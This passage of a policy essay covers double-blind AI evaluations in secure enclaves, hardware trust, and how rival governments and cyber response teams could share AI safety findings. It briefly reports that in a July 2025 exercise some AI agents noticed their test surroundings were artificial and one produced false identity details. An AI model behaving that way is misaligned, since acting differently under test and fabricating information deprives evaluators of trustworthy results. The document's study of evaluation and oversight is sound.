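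Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype, but with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the full version scored 58.9% on the graphics chip, so keeping the test secret made its results harder to compare. They expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves would reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary chip.

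Trials with AI companies began cautiously. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial by staff from Anthropic, the British institute and the nonprofit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and questions from a public biology dataset, so there were no secrets to protect. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with one of its proprietary Gemini models. The testers could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and Google could not see the testers' questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* presents this as the first test of its kind on such an advanced model. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and hopes to use the results in voluntary standards.

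The Gemini pilot is a big step because it shows that the method works with a commercially valuable model. But the parties were not rivals, and the pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so a Chinese agency would have to trust that Google had not built a way to read its questions. Nobody seems to have shown publicly that two rival governments can use an enclave, or that an enclave can handle a long test in which an agent uses many tools.

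Relying on the enclave means trusting its maker. In October 2025 university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract secret keys using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A government that owns the data centre would have that access. The two sides could run the test on hardware from several makers, and each could believe the result from the maker it trusted. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions. A neutral data centre with inspectors from both countries might help, though it would bring back some of the mistrust that the technology was supposed to avoid.

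A sealed test also makes mistakes harder to find. If the three institutes in the 2024 pilot had been unable to read one another's code and transcripts, the faulty test that produced Singapore's 89.9% would have gone uncorrected, even with an authentic record of the result. Rivals could reduce this risk by first running the test on a public model, finding the errors together, and then using the same software on the secret model.

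A signed score covers only the model placed in the enclave. It cannot show that the developer has no more dangerous model elsewhere, or that the tested model would behave the same way outside the test. In the joint exercise of July 2025, some agents noticed that their surroundings were artificial, and one produced false identity details while advising people to use such "simulations" responsibly.

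### What rivals could safely work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines four risks of rivals doing safety research together. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about other matters, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides build together.

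The researchers apply these risks to four kinds of work. They judge that rivals can more easily share research on verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system) and shared protocols (written rules and good practice) than work on evaluations or on common infrastructure such as computing power. This judgement rests on reasoning rather than measurement, but the reasons are good. A method for checking how much computing power a company used does not make anyone's model smarter, whereas a test for biological weapons may contain facts that neither government wants the other to have.

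The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In the early 1960s Washington also shared the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over one another's territory using cameras with a resolution agreed in advance. An enclave that releases one agreed score similarly lets the parties decide beforehand what will be revealed.

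Verification carries its own security risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips will also see how it is guarded, and a rival that helps write the checking software might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in public and paying people who find flaws in it. That would suit the enclave method, since the test software can be public even when the model and the questions are secret.

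The protocols the paper recommends include a common definition of an AI incident, which the United States and China need for their channel anyway. It also suggests standards for protecting models from theft. Companies could follow the same general rules while keeping their own security measures secret. Both countries have a reason to want such standards, because a terrorist group could steal a model from either one. An American official might object to helping Chinese companies guard their models, but the general rules would reveal little that a competent security team didn't already know.

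The Gemini pilot has slightly weakened the case against joint evaluations since the paper appeared. The paper's concern was that tests of dangerous abilities would expose sensitive information, but a double-blind test could hide most of it. Rivals would still have to choose what to test and agree on what a bad score meant. The findings of Adan and colleagues also suggest that if only one country writes the software, runs the models and grades the answers, the other will have little reason to accept the score. Cai Cuihong's objection to risk assessments defined by Washington alone would apply to such a test. The two governments could start with a public model and harmless questions, as the 2024 pilot did, and see whether their scores matched.

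### What cyber defenders already share

Computer security teams have shared dangerous information across borders for decades. The first emergency response team began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. Most countries now have a national team that takes reports, warns possible victims and helps with repairs. An international association called FIRST has connected such teams since 1990.

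Cybersecurity teams have had to solve the comparability problem too. Since 1999 a public list called CVE has given each known software flaw its own number, so a bank in Lagos and a software company in Seattle can be sure they are talking about the same one. Many teams record the details of an attack, such as the attacker's methods and internet addresses, in a standard format called STIX. A companion system, TAXII, carries these records between computers, so a hospital's defences can block a harmful address within minutes, without waiting for someone to read an email.

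FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell a recipient how far a message may go.

| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individual recipients |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A stricter version of amber does not allow sharing with clients. The labels have no legal force, but they work because a team that ignores them will stop receiving messages, and its job depends on early warnings.

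AI testers could easily adopt much of this. A French finding about a model and a virus might be shared with a green or clear label on the score, amber on the edited examples and red on the questions. Numbered entries for known ways around safeguards would let testers in Canada and Japan see that they had found the same weakness. But a system built for network defence does not fit everything. It is safe to send a thousand hospitals an internet address, but not a prompt that gets weapons advice out of a chatbot. It would also be hard to record an attacker's name when an AI agent had broken in without anyone telling it to.

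Politics still interferes with sharing. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. The CVE list depends heavily on American money, and in April 2025 the US government came within a day of letting the contract lapse. But technicians who want to stop the same malicious program can often work together even when relations between their governments are poor. The response teams of China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Taiwan all belong to a regional group that holds drills every year.

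Companies could start using these teams for AI incidents immediately. The White House's new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Rozen. If those reports followed a standard format, American officials could remove the secrets and forward the rest to a foreign response team the same day. Australia's national cyber centre already had a 24-hour telephone line when OpenAI emailed its warning.
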